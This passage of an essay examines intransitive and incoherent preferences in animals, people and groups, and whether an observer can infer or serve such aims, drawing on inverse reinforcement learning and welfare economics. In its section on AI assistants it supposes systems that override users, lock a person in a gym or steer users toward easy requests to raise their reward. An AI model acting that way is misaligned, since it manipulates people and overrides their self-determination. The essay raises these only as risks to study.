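In these models the goal is a high rate of food gain, or survival, but the animal may not be aiming at either. Suppose our thrush merely inherited three habits: it takes moths over worms, worms over snails, and snails over moths. These habits may have spread because they usually brought in more food. If we put the bird in a cage where nothing escapes and let it eat only one item, it will keep choosing in a cycle. A thrush that works out which meal will be bigger will stop cycling and take the snail over either of the others, and the moth over the worm.

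The second thrush has a clear goal of its own and coherent preferences about how much energy it gets. For the first, the clear goal may appear only in our explanation of how its habits evolved. Tanya Latty, a behavioural ecologist, suggested to Nature News that some apparently irrational behaviour comes from this sort of mismatch between evolved habits and the problem an animal faces. Animals that usually meet one food at a time have to decide whether to eat it or keep looking, so they may be unused to choosing between foods offered together in a laboratory.

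Some cycles seem to depend less on the future than on how an animal senses its options. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes experiments on a roundworm that crawls towards attractive smells. At carefully chosen doses, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers ruled out the possibility that each worm ranked the smells consistently and the cycle appeared only when their choices were pooled. They traced the cycle to single sensory neurons, in which one smell can change the response to another.

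If the worm is trying to reach food, as its crawling towards smells suggests, the neuron's quirk is a fault in how the worm compares two routes to that goal, even though we could remove the cycle by saying that diacetyl smells different when trimethylthiazole is nearby. This is some evidence that an agent with cyclic preferences can still have a determinate aim. Evidence from a person could be stronger, because it is debatable whether a roundworm has aims at all.

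### The bet that usually wins

A person can make choices that form a cycle by following an exact rule. Suppose a gambler is offered two of three independent bets at a time and always takes the one more likely to pay more. The first bet pays $4 with probability two thirds and $1 otherwise. The second always pays $3. The third pays $5 with probability one third and $2 otherwise.

The first bet pays more than the second with probability 2/3, and the second pays more than the third with probability 2/3. But the third pays more than the first with probability 5/9, because it wins if it pays $5 (probability 1/3) or if it pays $2 and the first pays $1 (probability 2/3 × 1/3). So the gambler's preferences form a cycle, although all three bets have an expected value of $3. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) calls this the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox and reports that cycles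 were sometimes the most common pattern when people were tested on similar lotteries.

Whether her preferences are really cyclic depends on why she uses the rule. If she wants to finish ahead of a rival who always gets the bet she turns down, they only appear cyclic. Holding the first bet while he holds the second is a different contest from holding it while he holds the third, and she ranks contests consistently by her chance of winning.

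But she may have no rival and simply want money. Perhaps she thinks that whichever bet usually pays more must be the better one. Then her preferences over the bets really are cyclic, and the dean could charge her for swapping them. Her aim is still clear, since she always takes $4 over $3 when both are certain, and she would drop her rule if somebody showed her how it was costing her money. She is pursuing a clear aim by a bad method, so her case is a counterexample to the strongest form of the precondition claim.

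### Several aims at once

Greta wants a flat with low rent, a short commute and plenty of space. She has found an attic, a basement and a cottage.

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | Attic | Basement | Cottage |
| Commute | Basement | Cottage | Attic |
| Space | Cottage | Attic | Basement |

If Greta prefers whichever flat does better on most criteria, she prefers the attic to the basement for its rent and space, the basement to the cottage for its rent and commute, and the cottage to the attic for its commute and space. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785, with voters in place of criteria. With only three voters and three options, if each voter is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, a cycle occurs in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%.

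Greta's rule ignores how much better one flat is than another. If she scored each flat on each criterion and added up the scores, she would get a consistent ranking. But she would have to decide how much rent a shorter commute is worth, and she may have no settled answer.

Ana's cycle has a similar source. Her choices fit a rule of taking the higher salary when two salaries differ by at least $1,000, and the grander title otherwise. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* attributes cycles like hers to competing attributes that give only a partial ranking. But competing attributes alone don't produce a cycle, since Ben's careers also compete on several attributes and his preferences contain no cycle. Ana's cycle appears because she fills the gaps in the partial ranking with a rule that lets different attributes decide different pairs.

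The mathematician Gil Kalai and the economists Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler developed a general account of such choices in 2002. In it, an agent has several complete and transitive rankings, called *rationales*, and each choice is the best available option according to at least one of them. Two rationales are enough to explain Ana's choices. Ranking the contracts by title explains why she takes A over B and B over C, and ranking by salary explains why she takes C over A.

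Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler proved that any pattern of choices from *n* options needs at most *n* – 1 rationales. Two are therefore always enough for three options, so the fact that two explain Ana's choices is not in itself evidence that she has two aims. They also proved that as the number of options grows, almost all possible patterns need the full *n* – 1. If two rationales explained somebody's choices from every menu that could be drawn from twenty dishes, that would be a remarkable regularity. For Ana, we need other evidence that she cares about titles and pay, such as what she says and how she chooses among other jobs.

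### Does the whole want anything?

Greta's three criteria are clear, but it is less obvious that she wants any one flat overall. If she compares the attic with the basement and then compares the winner with the cottage, she ends up with the cottage. Whichever two flats she compares first, she ends up with the third.

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that cycles like this make talk of the popular will meaningless. If, for every proposal, a majority would prefer some other one, the result depends on who arranges the votes. People can also vote strategically, and leaders can keep proposals off the agenda, so there may be a cycle even when the result looks clear. Riker thought elections could remove bad rulers but couldn't express what the people wanted.

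Gerry Mackie replied in 2003 that cycles are possible but rare, and seldom matter in practice. He re-examined the historical cases in which Riker had claimed to find cycles, and argued that Riker had misjudged what the people involved wanted. One case was the Wilmot Proviso, an attempt in the 1840s to ban slavery in land that the United States acquired from Mexico. There is also a theoretical reason to expect few cycles. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences contain no cycle if an odd number of voters all place the options on the same line, for example from left to right, and each voter has a favourite point and, on either side of it, prefers the options nearer to it.

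Mackie's reply is about how often cycles happen, so it doesn't help Greta, who has one. But Riker's conclusion seems too strong even for her. Suppose she also finds an annexe that ranks immediately below the attic on every criterion. On a majority of criteria, the cottage beats the attic, the basement beats the cottage, and the annexe beats the basement (on rent and space). If she makes the comparisons in that order, she ends up in the annexe, which has a higher rent, a longer commute and less space than the attic she started with. That is a mistake by her own standards. Her aims don't determine which of the other three flats she should take, but they rule out the annexe while the attic is available.

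Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is an agent only if it has beliefs and aims of its own and keeps them consistent enough to act on. Suppose a committee of three will appoint Ana only if she is both a good teacher and a good researcher. One member thinks she is both, another thinks she is only a good teacher, and the third thinks she is only a good researcher. A majority thinks she is a good teacher and a majority thinks she is a good researcher, but a majority opposes appointing her.

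List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent opinions, give all members equal weight, treat every proposition alike, and always produce complete and consistent group opinions. The committee could let the votes on teaching and research settle the matter. Its view would then be consistent, but it would appoint Ana even though two of its three members would not.

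This requirement is more plausible for groups than for people. The committee has no view of Ana until some procedure gives it one, so if the procedure produces contradictions, the committee may have no other view. Greta, by contrast, wanted a low rent before she adopted any rule for comparing flats.

### Giving every part a veto

A committee can also require everyone's consent. Before Wentworth and Lorell argued that agents have reason to fill the gaps in their preferences, Wentworth proposed modelling many agents as committees of *subagents*, each with its own utility function and a veto over any change. Such a committee never has cyclic preferences, because if every member prefers A to B and B to C, every member also prefers A to C.

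If Greta refused any exchange that was worse on even one of her criteria, she would exchange the annexe for the attic, but she would keep the attic, the basement or the cottage once she had it. Her aims would be the same three that gave her a cycle like Ana's, but she would now have gaps like Ben's. Either kind of incoherence can therefore come from the rule that combines the aims.

The members of such a committee may be fictional, as may the sets of utility functions that represent Ben's preferences. Two members are enough to reproduce Greta's preferences under the veto rule. One ranks the flats attic, annexe, basement, cottage, and the other ranks them cottage, basement, attic, annexe. They agree only that the attic is better than the annexe. The first ranking happens to match her ranking by rent, but the second matches none of her criteria. We would have to look beyond these preferences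 to find out what her real aims are.

Wentworth's best example of a real committee is a financial market. Traders agree to an exchange only if they don't expect to lose by it, so in an idealised market nobody can profit by leading them all through a cycle of trades. But economists can't generally describe the market as a single trader with a utility function. The price it will pay for wine depends on whether wine lovers or bread lovers have most of the money, and each trade can change that. Wentworth suggested that human minds may be similar, with several parts that want different things and negotiate over what to do.

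If so, it matters whether the aims belong to the whole or only to its parts. The fact that a market's traders want things gives us no reason to think the market itself wants anything. The same may be true of a legislature whose members agree on nothing. But Greta's criteria are all aims of one agent. She wants a low rent, a short commute and plenty of space, and getting any of them would please her. Her cycle is therefore a counterexample to the claim that an agent with incoherent preferences has no determinate aims, although nothing determines how she would trade one aim for another.

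A defender of that claim could reply that the coherence is in her criteria, since each one ranks the flats completely and transitively. But her criteria could still guide her if she couldn't say whether a large kitchen gives her more space than a large bedroom, and if she often misjudged rents. She can want a low rent only if her response to a flat depends reliably on what she thinks it costs. Felix's choices of job don't depend on salary in this way, but an agent can meet this condition without coming close to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory.

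## Can anyone identify or serve the aims of an inconsistent agent?

We could tell that Greta and the thrush had clear aims because we knew the aims before we looked at the choices. Usually an observer has to start from the choices. If the agent is inconsistent, the observer has to work out both what it wants and how it goes wrong, and one set of choices may fit many combinations of the two.

### Three accounts of a lunch

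Hugo eats in a canteen where the cook sometimes puts cake at the front of the counter and sometimes fruit. He always takes the dish in front. Most people would say that Hugo has some liking for each dish and that the layout sways him. But an observer who knows only what he does could also give any of these accounts:

- Hugo is perfectly rational. Taking the front dish is worth 1 to him and taking the other is worth 0.
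- Hugo is perfectly perverse and always does what he values least. Taking the front dish is worth –1 to him and taking the other is worth 0.
- Hugo values nothing. He follows a fixed rule, "take the dish in front".

All of these accounts correctly predict every lunch. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* how to construct such accounts for any behaviour. They represent what a person wants as a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The *planner* is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. The observer sees the behaviour and has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

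Their "no free lunch" theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given the right planner. The proof takes one line, because one planner ignores the reward function and just produces the observed behaviour. Watching Hugo for longer doesn't help, since the theorem holds even if the observer knows what he would do in every possible situation. Some other ambiguities in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour, disappear when researchers watch an agent in enough different environments.

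The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help Hugo. Suppose a helper has to fill his tray and knows only that each dish is worth something between –1 and 1 to him. If the helper serves cake but Hugo values cake at –1 and fruit at 1, he is 2 worse off than he would have been with fruit, which is the largest loss possible. Tossing a coin to choose the dish lowers the largest expected loss to 1, because the tray is then worth 0 on average when the right dish would have been worth 1. The helper can't guarantee a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which extends this limit to any policy a helper might follow.

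Coherent agents pose the same problem. Dora's choices would make sense if she liked contract A best, but they would make equal sense if she liked it least and always chose against her preferences. We can infer her objective from her choices only because we assume she is rational. We can't assume both that Hugo is rational and that he cares only about the food, so we need some other assumption to infer his objective.

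### Why simplicity isn't enough

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference won't lead an observer to the right account of Hugo. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

We can derive Hugo's behaviour from any account that predicts it by adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function". So no account can be much simpler than the behaviour. But we can also derive each of the three odd accounts from the behaviour by adding a short instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever he does", which is how we found a utility function for the twitching creature. The odd accounts are therefore about as simple as any account can be.

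A sensible account also has to specify how strongly the layout sways Hugo, and when. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Anyone who calls this a bias has to say how large it is for each product and each person, and the behaviour alone doesn't determine how much of the price is due to bias and how much to taste.

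This part of the argument is informal, and its conclusion is a conjecture. But we don't need the conjecture to show that simplicity can't distinguish a person's tastes from their exact opposite. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only two minus signs. So even if choosing the simplest account gave us a sensible description of Hugo, there would be another, almost exactly as simple, on which he hates everything he seems to like.

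The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in some language the sensible account is a single character. But we would have to know which account was sensible before we could choose such a language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either, because the account on which Hugo follows a fixed rule runs about as fast as a bare description of what he does.

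Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation can't supply them. Lewis's principle of charity is one such assumption. People must already make such assumptions, since they judge one another's wants and mistakes every day and often agree. But their judgements differ between cultures, and sometimes within one person. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice between gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

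Evidence from inside an agent can narrow down its possible aims. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player whose hand loses only if her opponent holds one particular pair of cards. He bets very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want him to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. These aims are opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action. If we could see that she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was above a half, we would conclude that she wanted the money. If she estimated it from his manner and called because it was below a half, we would conclude that she wanted him to win. But we would first have to know that a certain quantity in her head stood for her chance of winning, so we would still be relying on an assumption about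 what her thoughts mean.

### Inferring tastes from known biases

An observer can make progress in identifying an inconsistent agent's aims by assuming that the agent has certain biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers preferences while allowing for false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*. Someone who discounts hyperbolically might divide the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. She would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, since the $110 counts for only $55. But she would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, since 110/32 is more than 100/31. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

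In one of their examples, a woman takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, comes to a doughnut shop just before she gets there, and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to a closer branch. Her walk makes sense if she is *naive*, meaning that she doesn't foresee how tempting the shop will be from a few steps away. A *sophisticated* woman with the same tastes foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. We can infer from the naive woman's walk that she values the café more than the doughnut, since she set out for the café, but not much more, since she gave in to the doughnut.

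The program starts with a range of possible tastes, beliefs, discount rates and levels of random error. It calculates how likely the observed walk would be under each combination, then updates the probability of each combination. Given three walks by one person, two of which ended at the doughnut shop and one at the café, it calculated a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A program that allowed only for random error inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

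Evans and colleagues also showed the walks to 50 people, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. This is weak support, because the margin of error is seven percentage points and an even split is quite possible. Answers were clearer in another experiment, where 120 people had already seen evidence that she liked the café. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of her route. But both experiments test whether the program agrees with human observers. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, such agreement means that the program and the observers share some normative assumptions, which might still be wrong.

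A person may also choose badly because she is still learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who tries to infer what a person is getting better at by watching her improve with practice. They prove that some inference methods are reliable when she improves in certain ways, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

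An observer who models biases one at a time will miss any bias that nobody has thought of. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose starting instead from *resource rationality*, the idea that many apparent errors come from sensible use of limited time and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. An observer who assumes this can discount mistakes and give more weight to choices made after long thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this approach may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann had doubted related ideas, partly because applying them seems extremely difficult, and partly because explaining biases as good solutions to ancestral problems assumes that human goals are roughly evolution's goals. Resource rationality does seem to rule out the account on which Hugo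 is perverse, since nobody saves effort by carefully picking the worst option. But it does so by making a plausible normative assumption, that people are broadly trying to get what they want.

### The gym member

Even an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts the future may be unable to work out what she wants. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of –1, exercising –16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. The agent counts an immediate reward in full, a reward one step later at half its value, and a reward two steps later at a third. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth –1 – 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to staying at home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth –16 + 30/2 = –1, so she would rather go home.

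A naive agent joins a gym planning to exercise, but never does. A sophisticated agent foresees that she wouldn't exercise, so she doesn't join. A resolute agent joins and exercises, because she sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. Only exponential discounting, which shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay, rules out such reversals of preference for every possible set of rewards.

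Suppose we see a woman join the gym and go straight home, and we know that she is naive and discounts in this way. She may have the rewards above, or she may simply like joining things.

| | She wants to be fit | She likes joining |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | –1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | –16 | –1 |
| Reward for the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of joining, before she joins | 1 | 1 |
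| Value of exercising, once she has joined | –1 | –1 |
| Value of exercising, without discounting | 14 | –1 |

On both accounts, joining beats staying at home by 1 and going home beats exercising by 1. If she made mistakes according to the logistic rule, they would also be equally frequent on both accounts. But a friend who ignored the discounting and looked at the total rewards would make her exercise on one account and leave her alone on the other.

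Skalse and Abate prove that this sort of ambiguity is very common. In nearly every environment they consider, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but makes a different plan best for someone who discounts the next step at a different rate. This is also true for people who discount consistently, but a friend can serve such a person by planning with that person's discount rate, because the remaining ambiguity then doesn't affect which plan is best. The friend can't do this for the gym member, because no consistent rate matches hers at every delay.

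These theorems concern behaviour in a single environment, and observing the gym member in others may reveal her tastes. For example, if somebody offered her a pill with all the benefits of exercise, her answer would help show whether she wanted to be fit. But even if her friend knew her tastes exactly, he would still have to decide whether to support the plan she made at home or the preference she has at the gym.

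### How much consistency does measurement need?

Representation theorems usually recover beliefs and desires by assuming that people maximise expected utility. Neth points out that this makes the theory useless for giving advice, because we could then measure the beliefs only of people who already maximise expected utility, and they don't need the advice.

Neth's own theorem assumes much less. Suppose Ana would rather stake a prize on rain tomorrow than on 30 of 100 equally likely lottery tickets, but would rather stake it on 31 tickets than on rain. Then her credence in rain lies between 0.30 and 0.31, and a lottery with more tickets would give a more precise estimate. She must rank bets with the same two prizes consistently, and her ranking must stay the same whatever those prizes are. She also mustn't prefer a gamble on a prize to the prize itself. The axioms don't place these limits on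 her other preferences, so they allow her cycle among the three contracts.

We can also use the method to measure the credences of people who make some striking mistakes, as long as their simple bets are consistent. In a study that Neth cites, for example, people chose between two lotteries. The first offered a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The second offered a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96. Most people chose the second, although the first gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum, and sometimes a better one.

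Ana's friend would like to know what Ana wants as well as what she believes. Elliott's *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* derives both credences and utilities for people who miss logical connections, have incoherent credences, and maximise expected utility only for a limited class of gambles. The axioms apply to only some of a person's preferences, so they explain less of what she does.

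Elliott doubts that utilities make sense for someone who prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P and is indifferent about everything else, even though she has preferences. But he suspects that people with intransitive preferences may have utilities that are local or depend on the context. Such utilities would fit Ana's preferences, since she always prefers more money for the same title. Her friend could learn how she values different salaries for a full professor and still not know how she weighs salary against rank.

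Like Zynda, Elliott stresses that a representation is unique only if we assume a rule for combining credences and utilities. Armstrong and Mindermann would call such a rule part of the planner. Weaker axioms let us measure the attitudes of less rational people, but we still have to assume something about how their attitudes produce their choices.

### Counting only uncontradicted choices

Perhaps we can serve people without working out what they want. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose to judge a person's welfare by her choices, using only the choices that her other choices don't contradict. They rank option A above option B if she never chooses B when A is available.

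Suppose Hugo's canteen also sells dry biscuits, which he never takes when there is cake or fruit. On this rule, cake and fruit both rank above biscuits. Neither ranks above the other, since he sometimes takes cake when he could have fruit and sometimes the reverse, so the rule turns his inconsistency into a gap like Ben's. A helper may bring him cake or fruit, but not a biscuit.

This ranking can never contain a cycle. If it did, we could offer the person all the options in the cycle at once. Bernheim and Rangel assume only that she would choose something from any finite set of options, so she would have to choose one of these. But each ranks below another that is also available, so by the definition of the ranking she would never choose it. By Sen's result, a helper with finitely many options can therefore always find one that no other outranks.

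The rule even gives an answer for Ana. Suppose she takes B whenever all three contracts are available. She then sometimes takes B when she could have A, and sometimes takes A when she could have B, so neither ranks above the other. But she never takes C when she could have B, or A when she could have C, so B ranks above C, and C above A. The ranking isn't transitive, since B doesn't rank above A. Still, B is the only contract with nothing ranked above it, so a friend with authority to sign for her should sign B.

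That is less impressive than it sounds, because the friend is only copying what Ana would do. If she took a different contract each time she faced all three, every ranking would disappear and the friend could sign any of them. Random slips have the same effect. The tea taster who likes Assam best still picks Darjeeling over it 12% of the time, so if we watch him long enough, the rule will stop ranking his teas. Bernheim and Rangel allow for such problems by letting an analyst leave out some choices, such as those a person made while confused or manipulated. The analyst then needs a basis for deciding which choices to leave out.

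The analyst also has to decide what counts as the same option. If the position of the cake were part of what Hugo was choosing, he would never contradict himself. Bernheim and Rangel treat such a feature as an *ancillary condition*, which may affect a choice but does not affect how good the outcome is. One test they suggest is whether the feature would change if somebody else chose on the person's behalf. The moment when a car buyer decides would change, so it is ancillary, but the colour of the car would not. They add that if every feature of a decision counted as part of the options, each option would appear in only one decision, and we could learn little from the buyer's past choices about what to choose for her.

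By this test, the time at which the gym member chooses is an ancillary condition. Before she joins, she would choose to exercise, and afterwards she would choose to go home, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. Some people would trust the earlier choice because she wasn't yet tempted, while others would trust the later one because only then does she fully appreciate what exercise is like. Bernheim and Rangel hold that her choices can't settle which view is right, and prefer to leave the question open.

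### Is there a rational person inside?

Many behavioural economists treat choices that depend on irrelevant features of the context as mistakes, and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. This is called *preference purification*, and it makes good sense in some cases. If Hugo takes the cake because a pillar hides the fruit, we can ask what he would take if he could see both.

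Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that the approach models a person as an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell contains all the quirks psychologists have discovered and stops the inner agent from getting what it wants. But the economists who use this model offer no psychology of the inner agent and just assume that it is rational.

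Suppose Hugo can see both the cake and the fruit, and knows all about their taste and their effect on his health. Seeing the cake first still makes him want it. He has no false belief, and it isn't obvious that he has reasoned badly. If we removed the influence of the layout, we might find that he preferred fruit all along, or we might find no preference at all. Someone who insists that he must have an underlying true preference is assuming a coherence that his choices lacked.

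The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned this criticism. *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply by Infante and colleagues, acknowledges that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently, by distinguishing *procedural* rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from *structural* rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural view, purified preferences don't have to belong to anyone inside Hugo.

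This avoids the inner agent, but coherence alone doesn't pick out one set of purified preferences, since Ana could become coherent by reversing any one of her three. We would need some reason to think that a particular one was the mistake. If she took C over A in a hurry, having misread the salary, we should discount that choice. But if she made all three choices carefully, we have no basis for deciding which preference to reverse.

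*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result. It sets out four axioms behind standard and behavioural welfare economics, and finds that behavioural approaches differ mainly in which of two of these axioms they use to get from choices to welfare. One is *consumer sovereignty*, which roughly means deferring to what people choose. The other requires that the preferences we use to judge welfare do not depend on context. Hugo's case suggests why it is hard to keep both. If we always defer to him, what is best for him changes whenever the cook rearranges the counter, so to get a stable verdict we must overrule some of his lunch choices.

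### Keeping options open

In 2004 Robert Sugden proposed valuing people's opportunities instead of looking for coherent preferences. Under his *opportunity criterion*, it is good for people to be able to get what they might want, whether or not they want the same thing tomorrow. The canteen should sell both cake and fruit, and nobody needs to know which Hugo really prefers. Ana's friend would serve her best by keeping all three contracts open until she signs one herself.

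The proposal appeals to anyone who distrusts planners, but some people would rather have fewer opportunities. The sophisticated woman in the example from Evans and colleagues walks further to avoid passing the doughnut shop, and would presumably be glad if it closed for the day. A sophisticated gym member might pay for a contract that fined her for going home. Counting the chance to bind oneself as another opportunity does not solve the problem, because a woman who binds herself loses options she will want later, and we must again ask which of her preferences to respect.

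The dean's money pump also consists entirely of opportunities, since each offer adds something Ana wants at the time and she is free to refuse it. Someone who values only opportunity therefore has no complaint against the dean, though Ana may well have one. The opportunity criterion is also little help to a friend who has to sign before a deadline when Ana can't be reached.

### Machines that serve inconsistent people

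These problems are severe for designers of AI assistants, because an assistant may act for many people in many situations. An assistant that infers a reward function and maximises it could be dangerous even if the inference is right. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person is not fully rational, such an assistant can increase her reward by taking decisions away from her, or by changing her so that she makes them differently. For example, it might lock the gym member in until she has exercised. They try to define when an assistant is overriding someone's preferences, using the gap between what she achieves and the best she could achieve. But by their definition, an assistant that leaves her to make her usual mistakes may be overriding her too. They admit that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination.

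Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for such systems. People's preferences may be incomplete, they change over time and between contexts, and people construct them from values and reasons. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by each of her values, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Greta could easily rank the flats by rent, commute and space, and had trouble only with weighing these against each other. An assistant that recorded only her final choices would miss her coherent rankings on each value.

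Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single numerical reward is often adequate for a narrow task. Someone buying groceries, for example, usually knows how to trade quality against cost. But carrying such a reward from one context to another can cause problems. Suppose an assistant earns 10 for each easy request it satisfies and 4 for each hard one, and tries to maximize its total reward. It then has an incentive to steer its user towards easy requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an assistant could instead have complete preferences within each context and none between different sequences of contexts. It would do each task as well as it could, without trying to influence which task came next. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this in at scale. If it worked, the incompleteness would make the assistant serve its user better, and the assistant would still have an objective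 for each task.

They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role instead of preferences, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. They think developers already do something like this when they train language models on human comparisons, because the people who compare two answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they want for themselves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this criticism and adds that the comparisons don't update as the user and the world change.

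On this view, a good assistant doesn't claim to be sure what a person wants. It recognises that some choices are hard, helps her make them with better information, and takes no side on which option is best. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others on her behalf. So it would describe both careers to Ben without nudging him towards one. A system with complete preferences of its own might reliably push him towards law before he had formed any preference.

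This ideal still requires normative assumptions about when help becomes manipulation and which changes in a person's values are legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have the answers, and think society should decide such questions collectively. An advantage of their proposal is that it makes the assumptions explicit, so people can dispute them.

An assistant of this kind could point out to Ana that her three preferences form a cycle, ask whether she is equally sure of all three, and work out what each contract would mean for her over several years. It could also warn her about the dean. If she still had no settled view and it had to sign something before midnight, it couldn't claim that any of the three contracts was the one she really wanted, but it would have enough information to turn down an assistant professorship at $5,000.

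## How incoherent are people and language models in practice?

Ana and Hugo are invented, with inconsistencies chosen to fit the examples. Real people and AI systems contradict themselves in some choices and not in others, so it matters how often they do it and how much they lose by it.

### A score for contradictions

Suppose Ivo has 10 euros to spend on apples and pears. In one market apples cost 2 euros a kilo and pears cost 1 euro, and he buys 4 kilos of apples and 2 of pears. In another market the prices are swapped, and he buys 2 kilos of apples and 4 of pears, again spending all 10 euros. In the first market he could have bought the second basket for 8 euros, which suggests that he prefers the first basket. But in the second market he could have bought the first basket for 8 euros, which suggests the opposite.

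In 1972 the economist Sydney Afriat proposed an index of how serious such contradictions are. We count a basket as rejected only if it would have cost less than a certain share of what the buyer spent. Ivo contradicts himself if the share is 100%, and still does at 90%, because 8 euros is less than 9. The contradiction disappears once the share falls to 80%, so his index is 0.8. If he really prefers the second basket, he wasted 2 of his 10 euros in the first market.

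A buyer scores 1 if no purchases contradict each other, either directly or through a chain of other purchases. Afriat proved that some utility function then fits all the purchases, so it can represent the buyer's objective. That function need not be an expected utility, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee full coherence.

A high score also means little if the buyer had few chances to fail. Suppose Felix spends his 10 euros at random in each market. A third of the baskets he might buy in either market would also have been affordable in the other. He contradicts himself only if both purchases fall in those thirds, which has a probability of 1/9, so he gets a perfect score eight times out of nine. A low score can also mislead, because someone with gaps in their preferences like Ben's may take one basket today and the other tomorrow without going against any preference.

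### Tokens and gambles

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues used this index in an experiment with 1,182 Dutch households. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided tokens between a red and a blue account, at an exchange rate that changed every time. Each account had an equal chance of being the one that paid out. The 25 rounds give 300 pairs of choices to compare, so a participant who chose at random would be unlikely to get a perfect score.

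The average score was about 0.88, but participants varied. Choi and colleagues found that men, younger people, and people with higher incomes or more education were more consistent. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, after the researchers adjusted for income, education and family structure. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that inconsistency wastes resources even when nobody exploits it, although some other trait, such as patience with numbers, may improve both scores and savings. An average score of 0.88 is no reason to doubt that these households wanted money.

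The index doesn't distinguish people whose preferences form a stable cycle from people who make slips. The most famous evidence of stable cycles comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used gambles like these:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
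| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected some people to choose the bigger prize when they compared neighbours, but the better chance of winning when they compared a with e. These choices would form a cycle like Ana's, with prizes in place of titles and chances in place of pay. After a preliminary test, he picked eight of 18 students and offered them each pair 20 times. Several chose as he had predicted.

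Researchers still dispute whether Tversky's participants really had cyclic preferences. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that Tversky's statistics did not allow each participant to have a different true ranking. In *Transitivity of preferences*, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober review evidence that includes Tversky's data and find no unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals. They argue that a claim of intransitivity needs evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt".

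One source of doubt is that a person's ranking may change from one trial to the next. Suppose a student ranks three gambles ABC in a third of the trials, BCA in another third, and CAB in the rest. She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each in two thirds of the trials. Her majority choices form a cycle, as the votes of three people might, although her ranking is transitive at every moment.

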